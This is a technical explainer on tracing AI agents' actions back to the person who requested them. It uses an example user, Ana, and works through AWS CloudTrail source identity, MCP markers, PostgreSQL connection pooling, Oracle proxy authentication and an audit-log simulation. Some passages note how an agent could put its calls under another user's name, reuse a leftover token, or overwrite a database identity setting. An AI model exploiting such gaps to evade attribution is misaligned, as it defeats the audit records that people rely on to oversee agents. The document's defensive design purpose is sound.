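Step 3 also treats every division as possible, but real grants have start times and limits. If grant 1 allowed only reading, the agent could not have written the Drive file under it. If Ana made her second request at 4:00, it cannot have led to an UPDATE at 2:03. An auditor who has the grants themselves can often rule out most of the 62 divisions, and sometimes all but one.

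For the tracing test, the auditor also needs less than Mishra and Sharad set out to recover, because it is enough to identify the person without identifying the specific grant. If both grants came from Ana, all 62 divisions lead to her and the trace is resolved. In another of Mishra and Sharad's examples, a user's agent reads and writes documents and posts to Slack, producing five events in five separate traces. Grouping the events by time gives one job, by service two, and by trace five. All five events come from the same user, so the originating principal is clear under any of these groupings.

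The result matters for the test when the grants come from different people. If grant 1 is Ana's and grant 2 is Ben's, and the log records only `recon_svc`, the trace can't show which of them authorised the call. Recording the user's name on each event would resolve this, even without a delegation identifier. The identifier is still useful for finding calls made under a grant after Ana withdrew it, or everything the agent did in one job.

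### How badly the usual methods do

Mishra and Sharad, who both work at the log-analysis company Splunk, tested how well common methods sort events by grant. They simulated 10,000 users and 100,000 agents working with a million files, a thousand code repositories and a hundred message channels. Each grant led to between 20 and 500 events, and 10% to 40% of users had at least two grants. Only 60% to 80% of events had a trace identifier. They ran each of three workflows 3,000 times:

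- **Parallel reads:** an agent reads from several tools at once and then combines the results.
- **Several agents:** an agent starts others and passes some of its authority to them.
- **Retries:** an agent tries steps, fails, goes back and tries again.

Mishra and Sharad compared three ways of grouping the events. "Trace only" groups events that share a trace identifier, and uses session or task identifiers where there is none. "Time window" groups events that happen within 5 seconds, 30 seconds or 2 minutes of each other, whichever works best. "Combined" merges trace and session groups using time, user, agent and tool. They consider the combined method close to current practice in security teams.

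Ambiguity is the number of different groupings that fit the evidence, and recall is the share of a grant's events that the method finds. The best score for both is 1. The table gives medians, with the 95th percentile for ambiguity and the 5th percentile for recall in brackets to show the bad cases.

| Workflow | Measure | Trace only | Time window | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel reads | Ambiguity | 1 (2) | 169 (314) | 1,543 (1,543) |
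| | Recall | 0.06 (0.03) | 1 (0.79) | 1 (1) |
| Several agents | Ambiguity | 1 (1) | 10,856 (12,379) | 107,718 (107,718) |
| | Recall | 1 (0.50) | 1 (1) | 1 (1) |
| Retries | Ambiguity | 1 (2) | 130 (236) | 1,107 (1,107) |
| | Recall | 0.04 (0.03) | 1 (0.68) | 1 (1) |

These figures come from the paper's results table, where both the 10,856 and the 0.79 are listed under time windows. In the paper's text, the 10,856 is instead the result for the trace-only method and the 0.79 is the result for the combined method. The table is more plausible, at least for the 10,856, because each grant in the workflow with several agents happened to produce one connected trace, which is the easiest case for trace-only grouping.

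Trace-only grouping did very badly in the other two workflows. In the parallel workflow, it split a typical grant into 35 disconnected pieces and found only 6% of the events. The figures were 55 pieces and 4% in the workflow with retries. Its ambiguity score was still a perfect 1, because the method gives a single answer and the score doesn't reflect whether that answer is right.

The combined method has much higher recall, 1 everywhere, but recall doesn't fall when a method groups unrelated events together. Putting every event in the company into one group would also score 1. Mishra and Sharad don't report precision, the share of events in a group that belong there, which matters more to an auditor. If a group contained all of Ana's calls and all of Ben's, it would have perfect recall for both, but an auditor couldn't use it to tell their calls apart.

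Mishra and Sharad's own method attaches a delegation identifier to each call at a gateway, a component that the agent's calls pass through. It scores 1 on both measures, but as they acknowledge, it does so by construction, because the gateway that attaches the identifier also records the correct answer. The scores cover only calls that went through the gateway, which was set to handle 80% of calls in the simulation. The experiment is therefore evidence only about how the usual methods fail under simulated conditions that Mishra and Sharad chose as a stress test.

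It also doesn't measure how often an auditor would name the wrong person. The paper defines overlap as one user having several grants, and the combined method uses the user's identity. Some of the ambiguity is therefore between jobs from the same person and doesn't affect who is named. Ana's company is worse off than the simulated one because its database log doesn't identify the user.

### The fields each link needs

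A delegation identifier is useful only if the company controls how it works. Mishra and Sharad want the gateway to create it and tie it to a logged-in principal, since an agent that could choose its own identifier might put its calls under someone else's grant. When an agent passes authority on, the new grant gets its own identifier and a reference to the old one. If a call arrives without an identifier, the gateway should mark it "unbound", so that an auditor can tell a call without a grant from a lost record. An ordinary session number can't replace the delegation identifier, because sub-agents and retries often start new sessions.

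The minimal format has seven required fields: the time, an event identifier, the delegation identifier, the person, the agent, the tool and the type of action. These fields are enough to name the person behind the gateway's record of a call, but they may not be enough to match that record to a line in the database's log, because the identifier of the item that changed is optional. If that identifier were missing and the sub-agent voided twenty payments in a minute, the auditor would have to guess which of the gateway's twenty similar records matches payment 88213.

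The table below combines Mishra and Sharad's format with the sample records from Kühlewind and Birkholz and adds what an auditor needs to match each record to the next. The identifiers in the last column are invented.

| Link | Where the record comes from | Minimum fields | Ana's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person to request | The application the person logs in to | Permanent user ID, login session, request ID, time | `ana@corp.example`, session `s-417`, request `int-08` |
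| Request to first agent | The agent or a gateway | Request ID, agent, trace identifier, delegation identifier, time | `int-08`, `expense-agent`, trace `7c1e…`, grant `g-204` |
| First agent to sub-agent | Either agent, ideally both | Both agents, parent event, trace identifier, delegation identifier and any parent grant, time | `expense-agent` to `recon-agent`, event `del-31`, parent `int-08`, grant `g-204` |
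| Sub-agent to call | A gateway or the sub-agent | Event ID, parent event, agent, person, delegation identifier, target, action, item, time | `act-72`, parent `del-31`, Ana, `g-204`, void payment 88213 |
| Call to the receiving system's log | The receiving system | The same event ID or a token fingerprint, account, action, item, result, time | `act-72`, `recon_svc`, UPDATE, payment 88213, one row changed |

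Ana's company already has everything in the last row except the event ID that would connect its database log to the sub-agent's record.

Surapani and colleagues would log more, including the original instruction, the tool's inputs and outputs, and the decision to allow the call. These help an auditor judge whether the call was appropriate, but the records can be joined without them.

Small gaps add up over a chain of five links. Nian and colleagues propose measuring "attribution completeness", the share of actions for which the full chain is on record. If each link is present for 98% of calls and the gaps are independent, only about 90% of calls have a complete chain (0.98⁵ ≈ 0.904). The copied chain that Besanson recommends would fill some of the gaps.

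The extra fields take up little space. In a small test with real tool calls, Mishra and Sharad found that their format increased the average event from 341 to 588 bytes, which would add about 90 gigabytes a year for a company with a million events a day. The gateway added less than 0.3 milliseconds to 95% of calls, though they expect the overhead to be higher in full-scale use. Searches took about as long as before but were much simpler to write. By their count, answering a question took at most three steps of matching and converting records, down from between 6 and 14.

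## Worked trace of a cloud API call

Suppose Ana's company keeps its invoices in S3, the file storage service of Amazon Web Services (AWS). The short log line for the file read, with `caller=role/recon-agent`, would then summarise a longer record in CloudTrail, the AWS audit log. If that record exists, an auditor can follow several of its fields back towards Ana.

### Whether CloudTrail logged the read

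CloudTrail separates management events from data events. Management events include creating a storage bucket (a container for files) and taking on a role. Data events include operations on a bucket's contents, such as `GetObject`, which reads a file. According to AWS's *Amazon S3 CloudTrail events*, CloudTrail does not log data events by default. Logging them costs extra, and they never appear in Event history, the console page where customers look up recent activity.

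Ana's company must therefore have switched on data event logging for the invoice bucket before 12 November. Companies can also log only selected data events to save money, as AWS's *Logging data events* describes. A company that logged only writes would have no record of this read.

CloudTrail logs management events by default, including the call that gave the sub-agent its role. With the default settings, an auditor could learn that a program took on the `recon-agent` role at 14:02:59, but not that it read invoice 20417.

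### From the read to the role session

This is the record of the read, cut down to the fields that matter for the trace:

```json
{
  "eventTime": "2026-11-12T14:03:07Z",
  "eventName": "GetObject",
  "userIdentity": {
    "type": "AssumedRole",
    "arn": "arn:aws:sts::111122223333:assumed-role/recon-agent/job-5512",
    "accessKeyId": "ASIARECONEXAMPLE",
    "sessionContext": {
      "sessionIssuer": { "type": "Role", "userName": "recon-agent" },
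      "attributes": { "creationDate": "2026-11-12T14:02:59Z" }
    }
  },
  "requestParameters": { "bucketName": "corp-invoices", "key": "inv-20417.pdf" }
}
```

The `userIdentity` element describes the caller. AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element* defines `AssumedRole` as a request made with temporary credentials obtained by assuming a role. Each time a program assumes a role, AWS opens a session and issues credentials specific to it. The `arn` ends with the role and session name, `recon-agent/job-5512`. Here, `sessionIssuer` only repeats the role and does not identify who opened the session.

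The useful field is `accessKeyId`, the ID of the temporary key that signed the request. AWS issued that key in response to a call named `AssumeRole`, and the record of that call contains the same ID. CloudTrail files are in no particular order, as AWS points out, so the auditor has to search for the ID and can't rely on neighbouring entries:

```json
{
  "eventTime": "2026-11-12T14:02:59Z",
  "eventName": "AssumeRole",
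  "userIdentity": {
    "type": "AssumedRole",
    "arn": "arn:aws:sts::111122223333:assumed-role/expense-agent/host-3",
    "accessKeyId": "ASIAEXPENSEEXAMPLE",
    "sessionContext": { "attributes": { "creationDate": "2026-11-12T13:31:40Z" } }
  },
  "requestParameters": {
    "roleArn": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/recon-agent",
    "roleSessionName": "job-5512"
  },
  "responseElements": { "credentials": { "accessKeyId": "ASIARECONEXAMPLE" } }
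}
```

The key in `responseElements` is the one that read the file, and the time agrees with the `creationDate` of the sub-agent's session. The caller was the expense agent, which obtained these credentials for the sub-agent when it handed over the job. The expense agent was working under a role too, so the auditor repeats the search with its key:

```json
{
  "eventTime": "2026-11-12T13:31:40Z",
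  "eventName": "AssumeRole",
  "userIdentity": {
    "type": "AWSService",
    "invokedBy": "bedrock-agentcore.amazonaws.com"
  },
  "requestParameters": {
    "roleArn": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/expense-agent",
    "roleSessionName": "host-3"
  },
  "responseElements": { "credentials": { "accessKeyId": "ASIAEXPENSEEXAMPLE" } }
}
```

The caller is Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service that runs customers' agents under a role the customer chooses in advance. AgentCore opened this session half an hour before Ana typed her request, and the session could have carried requests from any of the forty users. No record is missing and every key matches, but the trace is broken because it ends at a service rather than a person.

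The auditor may still be able to continue the trace using the session name, if the expense agent's own log connects job 5512 to Ana's message. But the expense agent set that name and could have used it for more than one session.

Matching keys can also fail in other ways. AWS warns that `accessKeyId` may be empty or missing for security reasons. The auditor then has to match the role, session name and creation time, which works only if no two sessions share all three. If the caller belongs to a different AWS account, the role owner's record may contain only an account number and an internal ID. AWS's example of such a record includes a `sharedEventID`, which the auditor can use to find the copy in the caller's account.

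Some calls need no search because the first record identifies the user. When a person calls AWS with their own user credentials, the type is `IAMUser` and `userName` contains the user name. For a request on behalf of someone in IAM Identity Center, the AWS service for staff logins, `onBehalfOf` contains a user ID that the auditor can look up in the company's directory. Neither case applies to a call that an agent makes under a shared role.

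### Source identity

Until 2021, the only way to find out who had used a role was to match keys across logs. That year, the AWS blog post *How to relate IAM role activity to corporate identity* described customers who had to combine several functions, notification topics and a database to do this. The post introduced an alternative called source identity, a short piece of text, such as a username, that is added to a session when it opens.

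In Ana's case, the expense agent would add `"sourceIdentity": "ana@corp.example"` to the parameters of its `AssumeRole` call. CloudTrail would then include the value in the record of the file read:

```json
"sessionContext": {
  "sessionIssuer": { "type": "Role", "userName": "recon-agent" },
  "attributes": { "creationDate": "2026-11-12T14:02:59Z" },
  "sourceIdentity": "ana@corp.example"
}
```

The auditor can now trace the read to Ana in one step. The record still shows the sub-agent's role, as delegation requires.

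The value also persists through role chaining, where one role session is used to take on another role. If the sub-agent took on an `archive-reader` role to fetch an older invoice, the new session would carry Ana's name without anyone supplying it again. AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles* explains that the sub-agent's permissions and the new role's rules must both allow source identity. If either does not, the request fails, so a configuration mistake blocks the call. In token exchange, a configuration mistake could let the call go through without Ana's name.

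A program can't change the source identity during a session because the value belongs to the session rather than to each call. `GetObject` has no parameter for it. `AssumeRole` does, but AWS denies the request if the value differs from the one already set. The caller can, however, choose a new session name each time it assumes a role.

The sample records in the 2021 post show one user taking on two roles in turn, with the same source identity throughout. They also show the same placeholder key in both sessions, but in real logs the second session would have a new key. An auditor who followed the example literally might search for the wrong one.

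The protection covers a session and any sessions chained from it. The expense agent's own session, `host-3`, has no source identity, so the agent can open one session for Ana and another for Ben. If it reused Ana's session for Ben's job, the record would name Ana, and the calls would be wrongly traced to her.

Some actions have no source identity in their records:

- Nobody set one when the session opened.
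- The caller used a long-term key and no role. The record then identifies the owner of the key.
- An AWS service, or a role reserved for one, carried out the action on behalf of a company's user. AWS lists this as an exception.

People can't use the AWS web console to switch to a role that requires a source identity, so they have to use the command line or the API. An administrator might therefore leave the requirement off a role that both staff and agents use.

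### What stops a false value

AWS does not check that Ana had anything to do with the session. It states that it does not control the value and that customers must control how callers provide it. They do this mainly through the role's trust policy, which sets who may take on the role and under what conditions. The protection this gives depends on those conditions.

The simplest condition is a list of accepted names. It would reject misspelled names and invented users, but if Ana and Ben are both on the list, the expense agent could still give Ben's name for Ana's job.

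A better condition ties the value to the caller. In a policy, AWS replaces the variable `${aws:username}` with the caller's username, so a person logged in as Ana can set the value only to "Ana". This works for people who use their own AWS user account to take on a role, but the expense agent calls AWS under a role and has no such username.

For an agent, the value should come from the login system. The expense agent would send AWS a token from Ana's login, using a variant of the call named `AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity`. The login system would have put Ana's source identity in the token before signing it. The trust policy for `recon-agent` might then include:

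```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Principal": {
    "Federated": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:oidc-provider/login.corp.example"
  },
  "Action": ["sts:AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity", "sts:SetSourceIdentity"],
  "Condition": {
    "StringEquals": { "login.corp.example:aud": "expense-agent" },
    "StringLike": { "sts:SourceIdentity": "*@corp.example" }
  }
}
```

If this is the only rule, the role accepts any token that the company's login system issued for the expense agent, and no others. As in token exchange, the agent can't change Ana's name in a token without invalidating the signature, but it could still submit a leftover token from Ben's job.

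An auditor should check which permissions the condition covers. In the policy above, it covers both taking on the role and setting the source identity, so a request without a source identity fails. AWS's sample policy for SAML, an older login format, applies the list of names only to setting the source identity. AWS describes the source identity as required, but under this policy a caller that set none would apparently still get the role.

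The auditor also needs the trust policy as it stood on 12 November. An administrator may have tightened it since, in which case today's version would make the old records look more reliable than they are.

### The AWS FinOps Agent

AWS uses source identity in one of its own products. The AWS FinOps Agent, still in preview in July 2026, helps customers examine their cloud spending. Everyone who uses its web application shares one "operator" role, and the agent calls other services under a second shared role, so a trace would normally break in the same place as Ana's.

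AWS's *Monitoring and observability* explains how the product avoids this. Suppose Ana asks the agent why the storage bill has risen. CloudTrail logs the start of her conversation under the operator role and the agent's `GetCostAndUsage` request for cost data under the agent role. Both records contain Ana's internal AWS identifier in `sourceIdentity`. An auditor can filter on that field to find everything she started, including the agent's calls to other services.

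These calls have a source identity even though an AWS service makes them, presumably because the service works through ordinary role sessions in the customer's account. According to AWS, both roles must trust the FinOps Agent service. The service adds the identifier to the session, so users can't choose it, and the auditor relies on AWS to add the right one.

Whether the identifier leads back to an individual user, as AWS describes, depends on how the user logs in. Identifiers beginning with `AIDA` belong to individual AWS users, while those beginning with `AROA` belong to roles, and a company with a central login system may give its whole finance team the same role. CloudTrail normally tells such people apart by adding a colon and a session name to the role's identifier. A source identity can't contain a colon, so the value is probably the role's identifier alone. The auditor would then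 need other records to find out which team member was using the agent.

CloudTrail also leaves out the content of the conversation, the agent's reasoning and its tool calls, which the product keeps in an internal journal. The CloudTrail records could show that Ana started the work behind a cost query, but not what she asked for.

### Markers for agent traffic

AWS has a separate way to identify calls that agents make through its managed MCP servers, which are services that give agents access to AWS. According to AWS, when one of these servers forwards a request, it adds two markers that access rules can check: `aws:ViaAWSMCPService`, which is set to true, and `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP`, which contains the server's name.

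In CloudTrail, the server's name appears in `invokedBy`, `sourceIPAddress` and `userAgent`. If the sub-agent had read the invoice this way, part of the record would be:

```json
"userIdentity": {
  "type": "AssumedRole",
  "arn": "arn:aws:sts::111122223333:assumed-role/recon-agent/job-5512",
  "invokedBy": "aws-mcp.amazonaws.com"
},
"sourceIPAddress": "aws-mcp.amazonaws.com",
"userAgent": "aws-mcp.amazonaws.com"
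```

AWS notes that callers can't forge these markers, because AWS adds them itself. That makes them better protected than a source identity that an agent supplies, but they identify the server, so they would be the same for all forty users of the expense agent. CloudTrail classes the forwarded calls as data events, so the company can see them only if it switches on logging for them.

A missing marker doesn't show that a person made the call by hand. An agent that can run commands can call AWS directly with the same credentials, and AWS acknowledges that such calls carry no marker. Calls through an MCP server that the company runs itself also carry no marker. The company can program its server to attach tags to each session, but those tags are only as reliable as the server's code.

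The auditor needs other fields to find the person behind a marked call. The managed server writes its own `CallTool` record, which contains a session ID and an exact copy of the request's parameters. If the user connected through OAuth, the resulting calls also include an identifier for the sign-in session. AWS describes using this identifier to match a call to the records made when the user approved the connection and AWS issued the token.

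It is less clear whether CloudTrail would show Ana's source identity for a forwarded call. According to AWS's *Forward access sessions* (2025), the mechanism the server uses passes on the caller's identity, permissions and session attributes, which suggests that the source identity would appear. But the exception for services acting on behalf of a company's users suggests that it would not. AWS's sample record of a forwarded read has no source identity, though perhaps only because nobody set one. A company can find out how its own system behaves by making one test call.

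### When the call passes through a function

Suppose the sub-agent uses the managed MCP server to start a function in Lambda, the AWS service for running small programs on demand, and the function reads the invoice. AWS's documentation implies that the markers would not appear in the record of the read.

AWS defines `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` in terms of forward access sessions, which it lists Lambda as not supporting. A Lambda function works under its own role, called an execution role. AWS says a similar marker for other services, `aws:CalledVia`, is absent when a service uses its own role. We can infer that `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` would also be absent from the function's calls, but AWS doesn't describe this exact case, so the inference is worth testing. Ana's source identity would probably disappear at the same point, because the function's session is not chained from hers.

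The marker should still be in the record of the `Invoke` call that started the function, but that call is another data event, which CloudTrail doesn't log by default. The record of the read would show the function's role, and an optional field, `inScopeOf`, can identify the function that received the credentials. If the function ran only once around 14:03, the auditor can connect the two records by time. If it was also running for Ben, the auditor needs the function's own log of which request led to which read.

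The company could avoid the problem by passing Ana's signed token to the function, which would use it to open a new session with her source identity.

### Equivalent fields in Google Cloud and Microsoft Entra

The other two large cloud platforms also separate the program that made a call from the person behind it:

| Platform | Field for the program or role | Field that may lead to the person |
|---|---|---|
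| AWS CloudTrail | `arn` | `sourceIdentity` |
| Google Cloud Audit Logs | `principalEmail` | `serviceAccountDelegationInfo` |
| Microsoft Graph activity logs, with Entra sign-in logs | `AppId` | `UserId` |

When someone acts through a service account on Google Cloud, `principalEmail` contains the service account and `serviceAccountDelegationInfo` lists the identities behind it in order. Google takes that list from the credentials used, so the caller can't simply type in a name. But if the expense agent used its own service account to act as the sub-agent's, the list would lead to the expense agent, not Ana. As on AWS, a company has to switch on logging for reads of stored files.

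Microsoft Graph is the API for files, mail and other data in Microsoft 365. Its activity log, which a company also has to set up, records both an application ID and a user ID when an application acts for a signed-in user. `SignInActivityId` connects the call to a login in Entra, Microsoft's identity system. If the agent uses its own permissions, `UserId` is empty and the trace ends at the application.

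## Worked trace of a database query and a call to an outside service

Two seconds after the sub-agent read the invoice, it changed the payments table. Suppose the table is in PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database. PostgreSQL can log an UPDATE in detail, but by default it logs nothing about a successful one.

### What reaches the PostgreSQL log

According to PostgreSQL's documentation, the `log_statement` setting controls which SQL statements are logged and is off by default. The value `mod` logs statements that change data, and `all` logs every statement. Companies may hesitate to turn logging on because the statements can contain sensitive data, including passwords.

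By default, each log line starts with only the time and a process ID. To get the account name, the company has to add it to the line's prefix. Suppose Ana's company did this and chose `mod`. The full line for the UPDATE would be:

```
2026-11-12 14:03:09.412 GMT [7133] recon_svc@payments/recon-agent
    LOG:  statement: UPDATE payments SET status='void'
                     WHERE payment_id=88213
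```

PostgreSQL runs one process per connection, so 7133 identifies the connection that carried the statement. `recon_svc` is the account that logged in, and `payments` is the database. The last part, `recon-agent`, is the application name, a string of up to 63 characters that the client chooses freely.

PostgreSQL writes this line before it runs the statement. An UPDATE that failed, or that the sub-agent later undid, would leave the same line, so the auditor should also confirm that payment 88213 changed.

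### Why the account belongs to the application

Opening a database connection is slow compared with running a small query. Many companies therefore use connection pooling, in which a program called a pooler keeps a few connections open and lends them to whichever request needs one. PgBouncer is a common pooler for PostgreSQL, and PgBouncer's *Features* describes three ways of lending:

- In session pooling, a client keeps its connection until it disconnects.
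- In transaction pooling, a client has the connection for one transaction, a group of statements that the database completes or undoes as a whole.
- In statement pooling, the connection goes back after every statement.

PgBouncer keeps a separate pool for each combination of database and account. If Ana and Ben had their own accounts, Ana couldn't reuse a connection opened for Ben, so companies usually give the whole application one account. Pettus complained on a PostgreSQL mailing list in 2018 that this works against a useful scheme of roles and permissions.

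Ana's company could still manage forty accounts, but a shop with a million customers would have more trouble. PgBouncer 1.26.0, released in September 2026, can remove pools that nobody has used for a while. Otherwise, the number of pools grows without limit when many users connect infrequently.

### The trace with only the account name

Suppose the company uses transaction pooling and the log line above is all the auditor has to start with. The trace goes as follows:

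1. The line leads to connection 7133 and the account `recon_svc`.
2. PostgreSQL's log of new connections, which is also off by default, shows that 7133 came from the pooler's address at 13:22, forty minutes before Ana typed her request.
3. PgBouncer logs successful logins by default. Its log shows that the sub-agent's server logged in as `recon_svc` at eight in the morning and stayed connected.
4. The sub-agent used that login for everybody's jobs. The trace is broken at the service account.

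A better pooler log wouldn't help much. If it showed which client had borrowed 7133 at 14:03:09, the answer would be the sub-agent again.

The auditor should also ask which version of the pooler was running. On 14 October 2026, PgBouncer fixed a flaw that affected versions 1.17.0 to 1.26.0. An attacker who knew one account's password could log in as a different account if both accounts used SCRAM, a common method of password authentication. If Ana's company had not installed the fix by 12 November, `recon_svc` in the log is weaker evidence that the sub-agent made the call.

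### Ways to carry Ana's name into the database

PostgreSQL has two built-in identities for each connection. The session user is normally the account that logged in, and the current user is the one whose permissions apply. As PostgreSQL's *SET ROLE* explains, a client can change the current user without logging in again:

```
SET ROLE ana;
SELECT session_user, current_user;

 session_user | current_user
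--------------+--------------
 recon_svc    | ana
```

Having both names available doesn't establish delegation, because PostgreSQL checks only that `recon_svc` belongs to the role `ana`. To work for all forty users, the account must belong to forty such roles, and the sub-agent can then pick any of them. The account name in the log line also remains `recon_svc`, and the `mod` setting doesn't log the SET ROLE command.

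A related command, *SET SESSION AUTHORIZATION*, also changes the session user, but PostgreSQL allows it only on connections that logged in as a superuser, an account that can bypass nearly all permission checks. Giving an agent that much power just to get a name into a record would not be worth the risk.

Many applications use a setting of their own instead, such as `app.user`. PostgreSQL's *Customized Options* explains that the database accepts a value for any two-part name, because add-on modules may need to define settings later. PostgreSQL therefore treats `app.user` as plain text, not as a person's identity. It does not add the value to the log line automatically. The company needs a trigger, a small program that the database runs whenever a row changes, to copy the value into an audit table.

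A trigger often runs with its owner's permissions so that ordinary accounts can't write to the audit table directly. Inside such a trigger, `current_user` is the owner, so recording it will log the owner's name for every change, regardless of who made it.

The application name is a simpler place for Ana's name, because the database can write it directly into the log line. But the database checks neither this value nor `app.user`, and the company would have to fit both Ana's name and the agent's name into 63 characters.

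#### Oracle and SQL Server

Oracle's database has a stronger option, proxy authentication. An administrator first allows the application's account to connect on Ana's behalf:

```
ALTER USER ana GRANT CONNECT THROUGH recon_svc;
```

According to Oracle's *Proxy Authentication*, the administrator can also limit which roles apply, list the permissions and revoke them. The sub-agent then logs in as `recon_svc` and opens a session for Ana. In the audit record, described in Oracle's *UNIFIED_AUDIT_TRAIL*, `DBUSERNAME` contains Ana's account and `DBPROXY_USERNAME` contains `recon_svc`. Another column links the record to the proxy account's login. The database has verified the application's login and its right to act for Ana, but it has not verified that Ana is involved unless the company also requires her password.

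Ana needs a database account for this to work. For people known only to the application, Oracle provides a client identifier. According to Oracle's *Preserving User Identity in Multitiered Environments*, the identifier can hold any value the application uses for identification. It has its own column in the audit record, so no trigger is needed to record it, but the database doesn't check the value.

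A newer feature in Oracle AI Database 26ai verifies the user's identity. The application passes an OAuth token with each SQL execution, and the database validates the token and takes the user's identity from it, according to Oracle's *Deep Data Security FAQ*. Oracle's *About the End-User Security Context* explains that the database then applies that user's permissions, while the pool's account needs only basic ones. Oracle says audit records also preserve the user's identity.

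Using the name for permissions makes mistakes easier to notice. Oracle A-Team's *End to End Identity Propagation for Oracle Database Tools MCP Server* describes an expense-claims demonstration in which two people send the same prompt through the same tool, with the same SQL, and get different results because they have different permissions. If the agent passed Ben's identity instead of Ana's, Ana might well find claims missing, whereas she would see no difference if the wrong name were only recorded in a log.

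Microsoft SQL Server provides the function `ORIGINAL_LOGIN()`, which returns the login that opened the connection, even if the program has since switched to another user with `EXECUTE AS`. Its audit records also have separate columns for the session's login and the current one. Both are useful when an administrator has been working under someone else's name, but with a connection pool the original login is just `recon_svc`.

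#### Comments attached to queries

An application can also put a tag in the SQL itself, as a comment that the database ignores when it runs the statement:

```
UPDATE payments SET status='void' WHERE payment_id=88213
/* user=ana@corp.example, event=act-72 */
```

The comment reaches the log whenever the statement's text does. It belongs to one statement, so it can't remain on the connection for the next user. But nobody checks it. It can also become outdated if the application uses prepared statements, which it sends once and runs repeatedly with different values. If the sub-agent prepared an UPDATE with Ben's name in the comment and reused it for Ana, the log would show her payment number beside his name. Preparing a new statement for each person avoids this but loses most of the speed gained by reusing statements.

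The options compare as follows, assuming that the company has switched on auditing:

| Method | Who sets the value | What the database verifies | Does it reach the audit record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL session user | The client, at login | The login | Yes, if the company adds the account to the log line |
| PostgreSQL current user | The client, with SET ROLE | That the account belongs to the role | Only with a trigger or with logging of all statements |
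| PostgreSQL custom setting | The client | Nothing | Only with a trigger or with logging of all statements |
| PostgreSQL application name | The client | Nothing | Yes, if the company adds it to the log line |
| Oracle proxy authentication | The application, when it opens the session | The application's login and its permission to act for the user | Yes, with both names |
| Oracle client identifier | The application | Nothing | Yes |
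| Oracle 26ai user token | The login system; the application passes it on | The token | Yes, according to Oracle |
| SQL Server original login | The client, at login | The login | Yes |
| Query comment | The application | Nothing | Yes, if the log includes the statement's text |

### How a pooled connection can name the wrong person

Suppose Ana's company chose the custom setting. The sub-agent sets `app.user` before each change, and a trigger copies it into the audit table. Each command is a separate transaction, so PgBouncer may send them to different connections:

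```
time      job  connection  statement                          app.user there
14:02:41  Ben  7133        SET app.user = 'ben@corp.example'  ben
14:02:42  Ben  7133        UPDATE ... payment_id=88190        ben
14:03:08  Ana  7120        SET app.user = 'ana@corp.example'  ana
14:03:09  Ana  7133        UPDATE ... payment_id=88213        ben
```

Another request borrowed connection 7120 between Ana's two commands, so her UPDATE went to connection 7133. Ben's name was still set there, and the trigger recorded it beside payment 88213. The trace leads only to Ben and its steps all seem consistent, but the attribution is wrong, even though the sub-agent had supplied Ana's name.

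A test with only one user would probably miss this error. By default, PgBouncer lends out the most recently returned connection first, so the SET and the UPDATE will normally get the same connection and the right name will appear. The error appears only when several people work at once, so an auditor should test with at least two known users making changes at the same time.

The log may not show what happened either. If `log_statement` is set to `all`, the auditor could see Ana's SET on 7120 and her UPDATE on 7133, but if it is set to `mod`, PostgreSQL logs only the UPDATE.

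PgBouncer's documentation lists SET as incompatible with transaction pooling, but applications can still send it, and this has long caused one client's settings to affect another's. Citus Data's *PgBouncer Connection Pooler for Postgres Now Supports More Session Vars* (2024) shows one client overwriting another's choice of how to display time intervals. Before PgBouncer 1.26.0, a client that changed `search_path`, which determines where PostgreSQL looks for tables, could affect the next client to use the connection.

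PgBouncer now prevents this for several settings, including the application name, by restoring each client's values when it assigns that client a connection. However, it detects a change made after login only if PostgreSQL reports it, and PostgreSQL does not normally report custom settings such as `app.user`. Adding `app.user` to PgBouncer's list of tracked parameters therefore does not solve the problem.

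The company could make PgBouncer clear the connection after every transaction, which it does not do by default in this mode. Ana's UPDATE would then have no name, because the clean-up would also remove the value she needs. This would still be an improvement, because the trace would break instead of leading to the wrong person. Some other pools clear connections by default. According to Oracle, its WebLogic application server closes the proxy session and clears the client identifier when a connection is returned to the pool.

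### The trace with a verified name in each transaction

To fix the trace, the company has to verify Ana's identity and keep her name together with the UPDATE. Suppose it puts a gateway between the sub-agent and the database. Only the gateway has the password for `recon_svc`. The sub-agent sends it the instruction "void payment 88213" with the nested token that names Ana, itself and the expense agent. The gateway checks the token's signature, audience and expiry time, and then runs one transaction:

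```sql
BEGIN;
SELECT set_config('app.user',  'ana@corp.example', true),
       set_config('app.actor', 'recon-agent', true),
       set_config('app.event', 'act-72', true);
UPDATE payments SET status='void' WHERE payment_id=88213;
COMMIT;
```

The `true` at the end of each setting limits it to this transaction. PgBouncer keeps the whole transaction on one connection, and the values disappear when the transaction ends. The trigger should refuse any change for which `app.user` is missing or empty, so that a programming mistake stops the UPDATE instead of leaving a gap in the records.

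For Ana's correction, the trigger writes this row:

```
time      14:03:09        login   recon_svc
user      ana@corp.example
actor     recon-agent     event   act-72
payment   88213           change  paid -> void
```

The auditor can now follow the UPDATE to Ana:

1. The audit row contains Ana's name and event `act-72`. Because the trigger wrote it in the same transaction, the row also shows that the change took effect.
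2. The gateway's record of `act-72` contains the payment number and a fingerprint of the token it checked.
3. The login system's record of that fingerprint shows a token issued for Ana at 14:03:08, with the sub-agent as the actor.
4. The expense application's record shows that Ana was logged in and asked for a correction to payment 88213.

The trace is resolved. The last step matters because a leftover token from Ben's job would also have passed the gateway's checks, but Ben's name would not have matched a request about payment 88213.

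This protection depends on the sub-agent not writing its own SQL. Any account can change a custom setting, so an agent that writes its own SQL might include another `set_config` call and replace Ana's name after the gateway has set it. Many database agents write their own queries, and for them a design like Oracle's is safer because no SQL statement can create a validly signed token.

### A call that leaves the company

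The UPDATE changed only the company's own records. Suppose the sub-agent also asks an outside payment company to reverse the second payment and return the money. Surapani and colleagues point out that the person who requests a task, the agent that chooses an action, the program that holds the credentials and the service that receives the call may all be different parties. Here they are Ana, the sub-agent, the gateway with the API key, and the payment company.

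The payment company can verify the key, but it has no direct evidence about Ana or the sub-agent. Its log might contain:

```
2026-11-12T14:03:12Z  POST /reversals  payment=pm-7731
                      client=corp-recon  request=rq-90c4
                      result=accepted
```

`corp-recon` identifies the customer's application. That may be all the payment company wants, because its contract is with Ana's employer. Even if the two companies used identity chaining to pass on her name, the log might contain only a substitute identifier.

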